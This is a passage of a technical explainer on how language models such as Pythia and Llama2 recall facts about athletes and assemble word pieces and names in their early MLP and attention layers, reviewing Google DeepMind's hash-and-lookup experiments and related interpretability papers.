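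Google DeepMind was concerned that when individual neurons are ablated, other parts of the model might compensate in complicated ways, making the effects hard to interpret. This compensation is called self-repair, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that it hides part of the importance of ablated components. Some of it comes from small sets of neurons that differ from prompt to prompt. In the nine-fact test, if different neurons compensate on the college prompt and on the draft-year prompt, removing a neuron could have unrelated effects on the two answers even if it contributed equally to both.

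Self-repair is usually incomplete, though. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. They compare a component and its backup to an OR gate, where either input is enough. With a perfect backup, ablating either component alone would have no effect, so both would look unimportant.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a different explanation of self-repair in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied four models that judged statements as true or false. Of the 81 later units they examined, mostly chosen because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth, 52 opposed the main signal roughly in proportion to its strength. They did so even before any ablation, so removing the signal also removes the opposition to it, which looks like a repair. The researchers also point out that zero and mean ablation remove a different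 amount of signal from each prompt.

I'd expect

 the uneven amounts to matter less in the nine-fact test, because a neuron's activation at "Jordan" depends only on the text up to that token. If the nine prompts begin the same way, ablating a neuron removes the same amount for every fact. Opposition from later units could still differ from one fact to another.

Google DeepMind replies that, if the strong hypothesis were true, researchers should be able to ablate each neuron independently and reason about the effect. This is a good reply for interactions among neurons in layers 2 to 6, which the hypothesis rules out. It is less convincing for compensation in later layers, which the hypothesis doesn't cover.

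Measuring neurons one at a time can also miss their effect as a group. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that patching scores for individual components do not necessarily predict the effect of patching them together. A more direct test would be to ablate the few hundred neurons that matter most for one fact all at once and measure the damage to the other eight facts.

### Where the AND arises

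The remaining test asks whether the neurons that write to L16H20 compute the AND themselves. It uses the score introduced earlier for telling an AND from a linear response, which Google DeepMind calls the non-linear excess. If $A$ means that the first name is Michael and $B$ that the surname is Jordan, the excess is

$$E(A \,\&\, B) - E(\neg A \,\&\, B) - E(A \,\&\, \neg B) + E(\neg A \,\&\, \neg B)$$

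where $E$ is a neuron's average activation over the names in each group. The linear neuron in this table has activation 5 + 2 × is_michael + 3 × is_jordan.

| Neuron | Michael Jordan | Other Jordans | Other Michaels | Neither | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND, plus a constant 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The last term is needed because many neurons have average activations far from zero. Without it, adding a constant to a neuron would change its score.

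To get the averages, the team paired every first name with every surname from its athletes with two-token names. For each athlete, this gives one real name, about 100 names that share the surname, about 100 that share the first name, and nearly 10,000 that share neither.

A neuron with a positive excess might only be passing on an AND from an earlier layer, so the team compared the excess before and after each neuron's GELU. If we use a ReLU for simplicity, the neuron at the start of this section has inputs of 1, 0, 0 and −1 for the four groups, an excess of 0. Its outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0, an excess of 1, so the whole AND arises in its activation function. A neuron that receives 1, 0, 0 and 0 from an earlier layer has an excess of 1 both before and after, so the comparison attributes none of the AND to it.

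For each athlete, the team kept the neurons whose excess increased across the GELU. They multiplied each increase by the neuron's direct effect on the sport readout through L16H20, calculated from the weights, and added up the results. They then divided the sum by the total non-linear excess that reached the readout. If the strong hypothesis were true, this ratio should be close to 100%, but the median was about 23%.

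So most of the AND signal that reaches the readout arises in earlier MLP layers, which combine the two names before the neurons that deliver the signal receive their input. Google DeepMind considers this strong evidence against the single-step hypothesis, because it means the computation has an intermediate step.

The team was also wary of relying on such a complicated experiment. The excess is already a difference of differences, and the change across the GELU adds another difference. The team repeatedly reconsidered how to filter the neurons and combine their scores. Many of these choices were subjective, although the team says the results seemed robust to them.

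A neuron can have a negative excess before the GELU. If the GELU then brings all its outputs close to zero, the excess rises from, say, −1 to 0, which looks like an AND even though the neuron outputs almost nothing. To avoid counting these cases, the team treated negative values before the GELU as zero. This might miss some real ANDs, because a GELU gives slightly negative outputs for moderately negative inputs. A neuron's output could be just below zero for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan and at zero for Michael Jordan. The team tried to allow for this, but the result was still far below 100%.

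Even taken at face value, the 23% ratio suggests that some neurons combine the names and write directly to the readout, which fits the view of Nanda and colleagues that the hypothesis may contain "kernels of truth". The ratio is lowered by other neurons that partly amplify a sport already identified by earlier layers, including one in layer 5 that favours baseball players.

A weaker account still fits all three results. Neurons in layer 2 or 3 might recognise names in a single step and write out their facts weakly, and later neurons might amplify particular facts. Blocking the paths between layers would then do damage, and most of the AND would reach the readout through neurons that did not compute it. The correlations between facts could also be low, since a neuron that amplifies basketball has little to do with where someone went to college. Repeating the nine-fact test on layer 2 alone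 would help check this, because in the simplified circuit its neurons receive only the sum of the name tokens and have no earlier lookup to amplify.

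## Do early layers hash names and later ones look them up? The Pythia tests

After the single-step account failed its tests, Google DeepMind proposed the "hash and lookup" hypothesis to explain what MLP layers 2 to 6 pass on to one another. Under this hypothesis, the earlier layers turn the summed tokens of a name into a vector that is almost unrelated to the vector for any other name, even one with the same first name or surname. The later layers then match this vector to the facts stored for that person.

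The team considered this the simplest hypothesis that explains why the model would have an intermediate step, since names that share a token have similar summed vectors even if the people play different sports.

### Hash functions and hash tables

Both terms come from programming. A hash function takes any input and gives an output that looks random, so even similar inputs get unrelated outputs. A program might use one to turn "Michael Jordan" into 4817 and "Michael Smith" into 90233. A hash table uses these outputs to decide where to store data. To find what it has stored about Michael Jordan, the program computes 4817 again and reads slot 4817.

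Google DeepMind uses "hashing" to mean only the hash function. The counterpart of a hash table is hashing followed by lookup. Some newer language models have an actual hash table built in, but in Pythia, training would have had to produce both stages in ordinary MLP layers, which have no numbered slots. The hash of a name is a direction in the residual stream, and two hashes are "unrelated" if their directions are close to orthogonal. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their overlap, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal.

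In this account, the lookup stage stores all the knowledge, so hashing should work equally well on names that never occurred in training. The team expected even a randomly initialised MLP to hash names decently, because hashing only has to obscure the existing structure.

Hashing names makes a very simple kind of lookup possible. A "baseball neuron" could have input weights equal to the sum of the vectors for every baseball player the model has learned, and an output that raises the score for baseball. By the linearity argument, this neuron can't work on summed tokens. For example, suppose the neuron covers just two players, George Brett and Derek Jeter, every token has its own orthogonal direction, and each name's vector is scaled to length 1. The neuron's input, before any threshold, is then as follows.

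| Name | Summed tokens | Perfectly hashed |
|---|---|---|
| George Brett | 1 | 1 |
| Derek Jeter | 1 | 1 |
| George Jeter | 1 | 0 |
| Derek Brett | 1 | 0 |

With summed tokens, "George Jeter" overlaps by ½ with each real player, so its total is as high as theirs. With hashed names, it overlaps with neither, so any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the names correctly.

Real hashes can only be close to orthogonal, because Pythia 2.8B's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, too few to make every name orthogonal to all the others. Two random vectors of that dimension typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. If a neuron covers 500 players, these small overlaps add up to roughly 0.44 on a typical name, compared with 1 for a match. A model could average out this noise over several neurons, or learn better weights than a plain sum. Google DeepMind also notes that lookup may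 take more complex forms that don't line up with single neurons and have less interference.

The hash-and-lookup account also fits the nine-fact test on Michael Jordan better than the single-step account. A neuron for "plays basketball" and another for "plays for a team in Chicago" could both take the same hash as input, so the same neurons need not matter for both facts.

### How well random layers separate names

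The calculation below illustrates how well a random layer would hash. It assumes idealised layers and is not a result of the Pythia study.

Two names that share one of their two tokens, such as "George Brett" and "George Jeter", have a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, if the token vectors are equally long and orthogonal. Perfect hashing would reduce the cosine to 0.

Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, give a formula for a very wide layer of neurons with random weights. For ReLU neurons, if two inputs are at an angle $t$, the cosine between the two outputs is

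$$\frac{\sin t + (\pi - t)\cos t}{\pi}$$

For 60 degrees this gives a cosine of 0.61, up from 0.5, so the layer makes the two names more alike. This happens because a ReLU never gives a negative output, so all output vectors point partly in the same direction. Even two orthogonal inputs come out with a cosine of 0.32. The effect builds up over more layers. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) analyses how the angle between any two inputs to a random ReLU network approaches zero as the network gets deeper.

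This common lean is the same for every name, however, so a later neuron can cancel it with its constant term. What matters for lookup is the part of each vector that differs from the average. With the average removed, the cosine becomes

$$\frac{\sin t + (\pi - t)\cos t - 1}{\pi - 1}$$

The table shows the results of applying both formulas repeatedly. The last column gives the input that the two-player baseball neuron would receive for "George Jeter" if it read the vectors with the average removed. For a real player, this input is 1.

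| Random layers | Cosine, average kept | Cosine, average removed | Input for "George Jeter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

Random layers do hash names, but slowly. In *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings*, Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2023) prove more generally that layers that apply random weights and a non-linear function, subtract the mean and rescale the result push any set of linearly independent inputs towards mutual orthogonality, at an exponential rate in depth. The theorem doesn't directly cover four names made from two first names and two surnames, because those inputs are linearly dependent. The rate depends on how non-linear the function is. On a scale from 1 for a linear function to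 2 for one with no linear part, a ReLU scores only about 1.27. Roughly 73% of the variation in its output is still a linear function of its input, and that part keeps the overlap between names that share a token.

Two layers would be enough for the tiny example, where a threshold of 0.85 separates 0.71 from 1, but not for a neuron that covers hundreds of players, because many names share tokens with several of those players. For example, if names that share a token have a cosine of 0.36, and a non-player's name shares tokens with three more baseball players than George Brett's does, the three extra overlaps add up to 1.08. That is more than the 1 Brett gets for matching his own entry, so a plain sum of hashes would rank the non-player above him.

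In a transformer, the original vector also stays in the residual stream, which slows the fall in cosine further. If a random layer's output were as long as the vector it is added to, the cosine after one layer would be about 0.46 instead of 0.43. Pythia has only five MLP layers for both the hashing and the lookup. If hashing is an important part of what these layers do, training has probably made them better at it than random layers.

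### Testing the strong version

In the strong form of the hypothesis, the hashing layers don't depend on the training data. They scramble every name in the same way and contain no information about which names belong to athletes. As with the single-step hypothesis, Google DeepMind did not expect this to be exactly true. If a model started with such layers, a few more training steps would probably make the hashes of known names more prominent and more orthogonal to everything else.

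To test one prediction about linear probes, the team ran two-token athlete names through the simplified model and took the residual stream after each layer. They trained a probe on 80% of the names to predict the athlete's sport, then tested it on the other 20%. Because the small dataset made the results noisy, they repeated this with ten random splits.

The probe must be tested on new names because a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels on a few hundred unrelated vectors in 2,560 dimensions. Even if names were perfectly hashed, it would classify its training names very accurately. It would fail on new names, whose hashes are unrelated to those of the training names. The probe can only succeed on new names once the vectors for baseball players share something, such as a "plays baseball" direction.

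The strong hypothesis therefore predicts accuracy no better than chance in the hashing layers and a sharp jump where lookup starts. But the summed tokens already allow about 50% accuracy, and the residual stream carries this information forward whatever the MLP layers do. Accuracy that stayed around 50% and then jumped would still have supported strong hashing.

Instead, accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, and probes on the full model gave similar results. The increase was larger between layers 4 and 5, which suggests that layer 5 specialises somewhat in lookup. A single neuron in layer 5 that responds to baseball players accounts for only part of this larger increase.

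The smooth rise in accuracy rules out a set of early layers that only hash. It is weaker evidence about what happens to any one name, because accuracy is an average over athletes. If the model looked up some athletes in layer 3, others in layer 4 and most of them in layer 5, the average would rise gradually even if each lookup were sudden. Recording the layer at which each athlete's sport first becomes readable would test this, although the result would be noisy with so few names.

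The other prediction is that hashing layers treat known and unknown names alike. Google DeepMind combined all the single-token first names and surnames in its dataset, separated the known names from the unknown ones, and compared the length of the MLP output vectors. Some of the random combinations must also be the names of real people, but the team searched for a sample of them online and did not expect this to affect the result much.

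Known names gave noticeably longer MLP outputs than unknown ones. This counts against strong hashing, because layers that ignore the training data would treat both groups alike. The difference appeared even in MLP layer 1, which surprised the team because the simplified model excludes that layer. It seems less surprising if, as the team thinks, MLP 1 helps later attention heads detect that a name belongs to an athlete.

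The extra length of the outputs could come from facts that the model has already looked up, or from a stronger hash, as the argument about further training predicts. The layers could also be responding to how naturally a first name and surname go together, since known names may be more natural combinations than random pairings.

The hypothesis holds up only in a modified form, which Google DeepMind calls partial hash and lookup. In this form, the mechanism is mostly hashing followed by lookup, but the early layers also hold some linearly readable information about the sport, which later layers significantly reinforce.

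### How far the layers break linear structure

Both versions predict that early layers break up the additive structure of names. The test uses the same four-name equation as the linearity argument. The team took two known names A and B, such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and swapped the surnames to get C and D, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If an MLP layer were linear, its outputs on the four names would form a parallelogram, so the midpoint of its outputs on A and B would equal that of its outputs on C and D.

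The team measured the distance between these two midpoints. To say whether it was large or small, they divided it by the same distance with C and D replaced by two arbitrary unknown names C′ and D′. If $M$ is the output of the layer, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert M(A) + M(B) - M(C) - M(D) \rVert}{\lVert M(A) + M(B) - M(C') - M(D') \rVert}$$

A score of 0 means the layer has kept the linear structure completely, and a score of 1 means "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" are no closer to the two real players than random names are.

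Most of the MLP layers scored between 60% and 70%, with layer 2 slightly lower than the others. The team then ran the same test on the residual stream. The score there starts at 0 by definition, because the input to the simplified model is a sum of two token vectors. It rose to about 30% after layer 2 and about 50% after layer 6.

Any non-linear layer would be expected to break linear structure, so the comparison with random layers matters more than the scores themselves. When the team randomly shuffled the weights and constants of the MLP layers, the scores fell to between 20% and 40%. Training has apparently made these layers much better at breaking linear structure than shuffled layers are. The scores did not change significantly when the team started from unknown names instead of known ones. This fits hashing well, because a hash function should work equally well on every name.

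We can convert the scores into the cosines used in the earlier illustration. Suppose that, after subtracting the average, all the vectors have the same length, names with no token in common are orthogonal, and names that share one token have a cosine of $c$. The score is then $\sqrt{1 - 2c}$. This conversion is only rough, because known and unknown names give outputs of different lengths.

| Vector | Score measured in Pythia | Equivalent cosine |
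|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs, shuffled weights | 20–40% | 0.48–0.42 |
| MLP outputs, trained weights | 60–70% | 0.32–0.26 |
| Residual stream after layer 2 | about 30% | about 0.46 |
| Residual stream after layer 6 | about 50% | about 0.38 |

One idealised random ReLU layer lowers the cosine to 0.43, for a score of 38%, which is near the top of the range for shuffled weights. A trained layer's output separates names about as well as three of these random layers in a row. The residual stream is much less hashed than "50%" might suggest. Names that share a token still have a cosine of about 0.38 after layer 6, down from 0.5 at the start.

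The hypothesis may still hold despite this. The stream still contains the original tokens, so the stream's score depends on how large the MLP layers' additions are. A lookup neuron can give most of its weight to the directions that earlier MLP layers write to and largely ignore the original tokens. In a later post, Google DeepMind notes that features such as "first name is George" persist through all five layers, although they help little in finding the sport.

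The test cannot show that the layers break linear structure to look names up, because the AND neurons of the single-step hypothesis would break it too. Google DeepMind considers the result unsurprising evidence that hashing happens, but not strong evidence that the early layers only hash.

The team still thought the finding was useful beyond names. If early MLP layers combine whatever features are present, interference between those features should build up with depth, and a layer would also represent combinations that nothing later in the model uses. For example, if a model has one feature for mathematical text and another for the word "the", an MLP layer will tend to represent "the" in mathematical text, whether or not it is useful.

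### A baseball neuron in layer 5

The team expected the lookup to be spread over many neurons, and mostly it was. But they also found a neuron, L5N6045 (neuron 6045 in layer 5), that looks much like the idealised baseball neuron. It was systematically more active on baseball players than on other athletes.

To measure how well the neuron separates the two groups, the team used the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen baseball player activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen athlete from another sport, so a neuron unrelated to baseball would score 50%. L5N6045 scored 89.3%. (It responds to a whole category of people, unlike the neurons for single entities that Yona and colleagues later found in Qwen2.5-7B.)

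The neuron also affects the answer, raising the score for baseball and lowering the score for football through head L16H20. When the team replaced the neuron's activation with its average over all athletes, the full model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, which means its typical confidence in the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559, or a confidence of about 57%. Zeroing does more damage, presumably because it also removes the neuron's average output, which favours baseball for every athlete.

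These are large effects for one neuron out of about 50,000. But the model usually still gives baseball most of the probability without that neuron, so other neurons must provide much of the information.

A neuron like this could recognise individual baseball players from their hashes, which would make it part of the lookup, or it could only amplify the result of earlier layers that have already worked out that the person plays baseball. The weights suggest it does some amplifying. Its input weights have a cosine of 0.456 with its own output weights, so it partly responds to the same signal it writes. They also have a cosine of 0.22 with the direction that raises the baseball score through L16H20, and 0.184 with the direction that raises baseball relative to the other two sports. The typical value for random vectors of this size is about 0.02.

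The team then removed all three of these directions from the neuron's input weights, and its AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%. If the neuron only amplified a signal in those directions, it should have lost its ability to pick out baseball players. Most of what the neuron responds to therefore lies outside the directions that the model later uses to read the sport. It is still unclear what this other information is. Layers 2 to 4 might represent "plays baseball" in a different direction, and the neuron might convert it into the form that L16H20 reads.

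### A test that turned out to show nothing

One member of the team thought they had found a way to settle this. If the neuron recognises individual players, it should respond to information specific to each one, such as "is George Brett". So the team took each athlete's residual vector and removed everything that could be written as a combination of the other athletes' vectors. With about 1,500 other athletes, this removes around 60% of the 2,560 dimensions. The team then applied the neuron to what remained.

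The neuron still had an AUC of about 60% on these remainders. At first this looked like evidence for lookup, because removing the other athletes' vectors should also have removed any "plays baseball" direction shared by hundreds of players, leaving only information specific to each individual.

But the procedure doesn't reliably remove what athletes have in common. Suppose every baseball player's vector is the same baseball direction plus a lot of random noise. Adding many of these vectors together strengthens the baseball part but always brings some noise with it, so the pure baseball direction may not be among the combinations of 1,500 vectors. Part of that direction is then left in each remainder, and the neuron can respond to it.

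The leftover can be large. Suppose that 500 of the 1,500 athletes play baseball, that the noise is equally strong in all 2,560 dimensions, and that the neuron responds only to the shared baseball direction. If its AUC on the full vectors is 89%, a rough calculation gives about 74% on the remainders. That is higher than the 60% that the team measured, even though this example includes no information about sport that is specific to individual athletes. Real activations are not this simple, but the result doesn't show whether the neuron recognises players or amplifies a shared signal.

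Google DeepMind reported the experiment anyway, for teaching purposes. Another member of the team thought that the alternative explanation had been obvious all along.

The neuron's behaviour on ordinary text is also inconclusive. On news articles it was systematically active in baseball-like contexts, and to some extent for other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in the heading "External links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". The team did not investigate this in detail, but concluded that the neuron probably doesn't represent baseball alone. The "External links" headings may have come from articles about baseball. A reader of the Google DeepMind series also pointed out that American football has no goalkeepers, so "goalkeeping" might activate a neuron that counts against American football. If neurons serve several purposes, as superposition suggests,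 a mixture like this is expected anyway.

### Why the partial version is hard to refute

Partial hash and lookup is compatible with everything the team found. Under this hypothesis, the early layers can contain some information about the sport, so the smooth rise in probe accuracy doesn't contradict it. Training can also have shaped the hashes, which is consistent with the longer outputs for known names. The broken linear structure counts as hashing, and the baseball neuron fits whether it looks players up, amplifies an earlier result or does both.

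A weakness of the hypothesis is that it would also have fit quite different results. It is that the mechanism is "mostly" hash and lookup and that the early layers contain "some" information about the sport, with no amounts specified. If the probes had been 10 points more accurate after layer 3, or if the MLP layers had scored 45% on the linearity test, the team could have kept the hypothesis and changed only their estimate of how much hashing goes on.

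The weaker single-step account, in which some neurons recognise names directly and later ones amplify their output, fits about as well as partial hashing. Even without a separate hashing stage, probe accuracy would rise gradually, known names would get longer outputs, and the neurons that combine first names with surnames would break linear structure as a side effect. Telling the two accounts apart would require showing that neurons such as L5N6045 depend on a part of the earlier layers' output that identifies the person but carries no information about the sport. The orthogonal-remainder test was an attempt to show this.

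Google DeepMind concluded that its evidence broadly supports the partial hypothesis, but that the hypothesis is extremely hard to falsify. In its later post, the team describes this as a general difficulty with looking for structure in a lookup. Each time it ruled out a concrete hypothesis, many similar ones remained, and these were often harder to test. The team knew of no efficient way to search through them, and so no clear way to avoid endless ad hoc adjustments.

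## How the first layers join the pieces of words and names

The athlete experiments could not fully separate joining a name from looking up its facts, partly because nobody knows in advance which vector a model should have for "Tim Duncan" after joining the two tokens. Ordinary words are easier to study. Llama2-7B has a single token for "table", so researchers can feed it the word as "ta" and "ble" instead and check whether it produces the same vector.

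In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter split 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama2-7B, a model with 32 layers. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine between the residual stream at the last piece of the split word and at the intact word, both taken at layer 30. The model's top prediction for the next token is the same after the split word as after the intact word for 78% of splits in the highest fifth by canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

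Llama2-7B handles "advanced" well when it is split into "ad" and "vanced", but fails when it is split into "advance" and "d", which looks more natural. Given the second split, it continues with "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

### A small signal from attention, then an MLP

Busigin and Pinter used the failures to help locate the mechanism, by patching activations from a successful split into a failed one. For example, "po" and "or" give a good vector for "poor" (canonicity 0.91), while "err" and "or" give a bad one for "error" (0.48). Both words end in the same piece, so any difference at "or" must come from the earlier piece, through attention. The researchers copied one component's output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run and measured how far the final vector moved towards "poor".

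Over thousands of such pairs, the attention output of layer 1 (counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. Patching this output also raised how often the model's top next token matched the one after the intact source word, from 3.5% to 27.6% of cases, whereas patching from an unrelated word gave 3.9%. The effect is mostly specific to word pieces. On a measure that also works for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same patch closed 51% of the gap for split words and 6% for phrases.

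Other pairs share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). Here layer-1 attention writes nearly the same vector in both runs, and patching it closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the layer-1 MLP output closed 53%.

Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention writes a small signal specific to the earlier piece, and that the MLP combines this signal with the last piece to form the whole word. Three attention heads carry most of the signal. Their output has an average cosine of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, compared with typically about ±0.016 for random vectors of this size, so attention doesn't form the whole word by itself.

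The evidence that the MLP combines the pieces is less direct. The last pieces of "folder" and "food" differ, so even an MLP that ignored "fo" would output something specific to "lder", and copying that output could still bring the result closer to "folder". The four-name test for an AND, which Google DeepMind used on Pythia, would help here. Researchers could combine two beginnings with two endings and check whether the MLP's output is more than the sum of one part for the beginning and one for the ending.

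Ablation does show that the MLP matters. Zeroing the layer-1 MLP's output at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP layer. Removing the layer-0 MLP lowered it by a similar amount, while removing any one MLP after layer 3 left it above 0.93. But 0.78 is well above the average of 0.65 in the worst fifth of splits, so the remaining layers recover much of the word without the layer-1 MLP.

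### Longer words, and the overlap with fact lookup

Words split into more pieces need a few more layers. Busigin and Pinter compared splits that differ only in their first piece and found the layer after which the vector at the last piece closes 80% of the gap. In Llama2-7B, this is layer 2 for words of two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six.

The middle pieces help by passing information along. When the researchers corrupted all the middle positions at layer 2, canonicity fell by 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. These drops were larger than the sum of the effects of corrupting each position alone, so the positions are partly redundant.

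The same two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, but at different depths. Joining two pieces took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, where attention depends on the distance between tokens. It took five to ten in models that add a learned vector for each absolute position. The three Pythia models in the study, which use rotary encoding and have 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, all reached the 80% mark at layer 3 for two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for four.

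If Pythia 2.8B behaves like these three, it is still joining words in MLP layers 2 to 6, where it also looks up athletes' sports. So the joining may not be over by layer 2, even though attention gathers a name's tokens in layers 0 and 1.

Parts of the gathering step are visible in the weights alone. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) split GPT-2's first-layer attention scores into terms that depend on position and terms that depend on the tokens. The position terms give higher scores to nearby tokens, and the token terms give higher scores to pieces that belong together. For example, "tarian" attends most strongly to "Liber", and in one head the top matches for "Jackson" are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". So GPT-2's first-layer attention weights, which act before any MLP, already store some information about which names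 go together.

Some evidence from training also suggests that models can learn to gather a name's tokens before they learn facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies. First-layer attention from the last token of a name to its earlier tokens emerged within a few hundred steps, while knowledge of individuals came only after a plateau. The researchers caution that this may be specific to their data, where grouping the name also helps to predict which sentence comes next. They measured where the heads attend, but not what information the heads move.

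### Is the inner lexicon a table?

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, had already proposed that attention first gathers the pieces and MLP layers then retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon". In Llama2-7B, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for MLP updates that resembled the embedding of the whole word. When they removed those updates, the share of words they could identify from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random updates had little effect.

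This test is somewhat circular, because the researchers chose updates that resembled the whole word and then measured how well the result resembled it. Their test on capitals is better. When country names were split in two, the model gave the right capital 88% of the time. Removing updates that resembled the country's name reduced this to 41%, while removing random updates reduced it to 74%. Recalling the fact therefore seems to depend on the joined word.

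Busigin and Pinter tested how closely the retrieval resembles a table lookup by multiplying the layer-1 MLP output by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal factor of 1, then declined. They argue that the lack of any step or threshold rules out discrete key-value retrieval, where a model matches a key and returns the stored entry.

That conclusion seems too strong, because a literal table would produce a similar curve. Suppose a table returns a stored vector $v$, which the model adds at right angles to the rest of the residual stream, $b$. The experiment multiplies $v$ by a factor $\alpha$ after the table has returned it. If the combined length at normal strength is 1 and the cosine with the intact word peaks at 0.95, the cosine is

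$$0.95 \times \frac{\lVert b\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert v\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert b\rVert^2 + \alpha^2 \lVert v\rVert^2}}$$

If we set the length of $b$ so that the cosine is 0.78 without the table, we get the following values. This calculation leaves out the effects of later layers.

| Factor on the table's output | Cosine with the intact word |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
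| 4 | 0.77 |

The smooth curve suggests that later layers have no sharp threshold for accepting a word. Testing whether the retrieval itself is discrete would require varying the MLP's input, for example by gradually blending the attention signal for "po" into that for "err". The MLP's output should switch abruptly if it works like a lookup table, and pass through intermediate values if it computes a smooth function.

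Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon rather than a strict table, meaning that a model combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. The ablations fit this description, since no single MLP layer is responsible for the whole result.

In some models, the joined vector resembles the sum of the pieces' vectors. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, ran word pieces separately through six models, added their vectors and tried to match the sums to whole words after a rotation fitted on other words. This worked well through most layers of Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse. In the two Llama 3 models, it worked moderately well at the embedding layer and hardly at all in later layers, unless the model read both pieces together.

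A good match doesn't by itself show that a vector holds the word's meaning. The sum of the vectors for "li" and "mit" can be enough to pick out "limit" from a list of words even if it holds none of that meaning. As with the summed athlete names, identifying the pieces is easier than reading facts that depend on their combination.

### Recovering a whole name from one vector

Busigin and Pinter's method needs a single-token version of every word, so it cannot test whether natural multi-token names work the same way. Other researchers have instead examined the vector at a name's last token to see how much of the name it contains.

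In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream. At the last token of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell rapidly in the early layers, both for the earlier tokens and for the last token itself. The same happened at the ends of multi-token words, but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model is combining the tokens into a single unit.

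They also turned the drop in probe accuracy into a score for finding the units a model uses. On 500 Wikipedia articles, this method found about 1,800 strings for Llama-2-7b, of which 45% were multi-token words or names, but it missed the great majority of such words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the strings were multi-token words or names, although others were plausible longer phrases.

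"Erasure" is a slightly misleading name, because the model can often recover the lost tokens. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector from a word's last token and inserted it into a prompt for Llama2-7B to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the word's tokens in 64% of cases. For about 23% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different inputs lead to different internal representations, and give an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from hidden activations.

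Feucht and colleagues trained their probes on general text, so the probes would also fail if the information about a name's tokens had only moved to directions that other text does not use. This might be why Google DeepMind could still find features such as "first name is George" in Pythia, although the two studies also used different models. Hashing would also make such a probe fail, just as erasure would.

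Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can reproduce a name from the vector of its last token. The names came from news articles, and most were two or three tokens long. They fed the model this vector together with a second one, trained to act as an instruction to write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. With new instruction vectors trained for random three-token strings, Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of the strings.

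However, much of the 65% doesn't require joining. Phi-2 reached 33% from the embedding of the last token alone, partly because some names are single tokens and others are presumably easy to guess from their endings. Averaging the embeddings of all the name's tokens gave 51%, though this loses their order, so "ITALY" could come back as "YALIT". Vectors from the middle layers reached 64%, 13 percentage points more than averaging.

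How often a name occurs in a large training dataset mattered more than its length. Morand and colleagues could train single vectors that made the model write out almost any name, so one vector has enough room for rare names. Models seem not to use this room when they can look back at the text. Phi-2 reproduced 93% of names when it could copy from the original passage.

Some errors suggest that the vector preserves facts better than spelling. From the vector for "Rangoon", the model wrote "Yangon", another name for the same city. It turned the Norwegian biathlete Ole Einar Bjorndalen into "Bjorn Dæhlie", a Norwegian cross-country skier. Averaging the vectors of all the name's tokens made names easier to reproduce, but made it harder to read a landmark's country from the averaged vector.

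Morand and colleagues also found no layer at which a name is complete. Removing a single attention or MLP block barely changed the final vector, except in the first layer.

Newer and larger models also join the pieces of words. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, split 500 single-token words in two and used five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to derive a vector for each word. The vector matched the right word out of the 500 in 98.0–99.8% of cases, while averaging the vectors for the two pieces reached at most 66.8%. They took the vectors from a fixed sentence that follows the word, so the result shows that the models still represent the joined word at later tokens, but not which layers formed it.

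### How much text do the early layers use?

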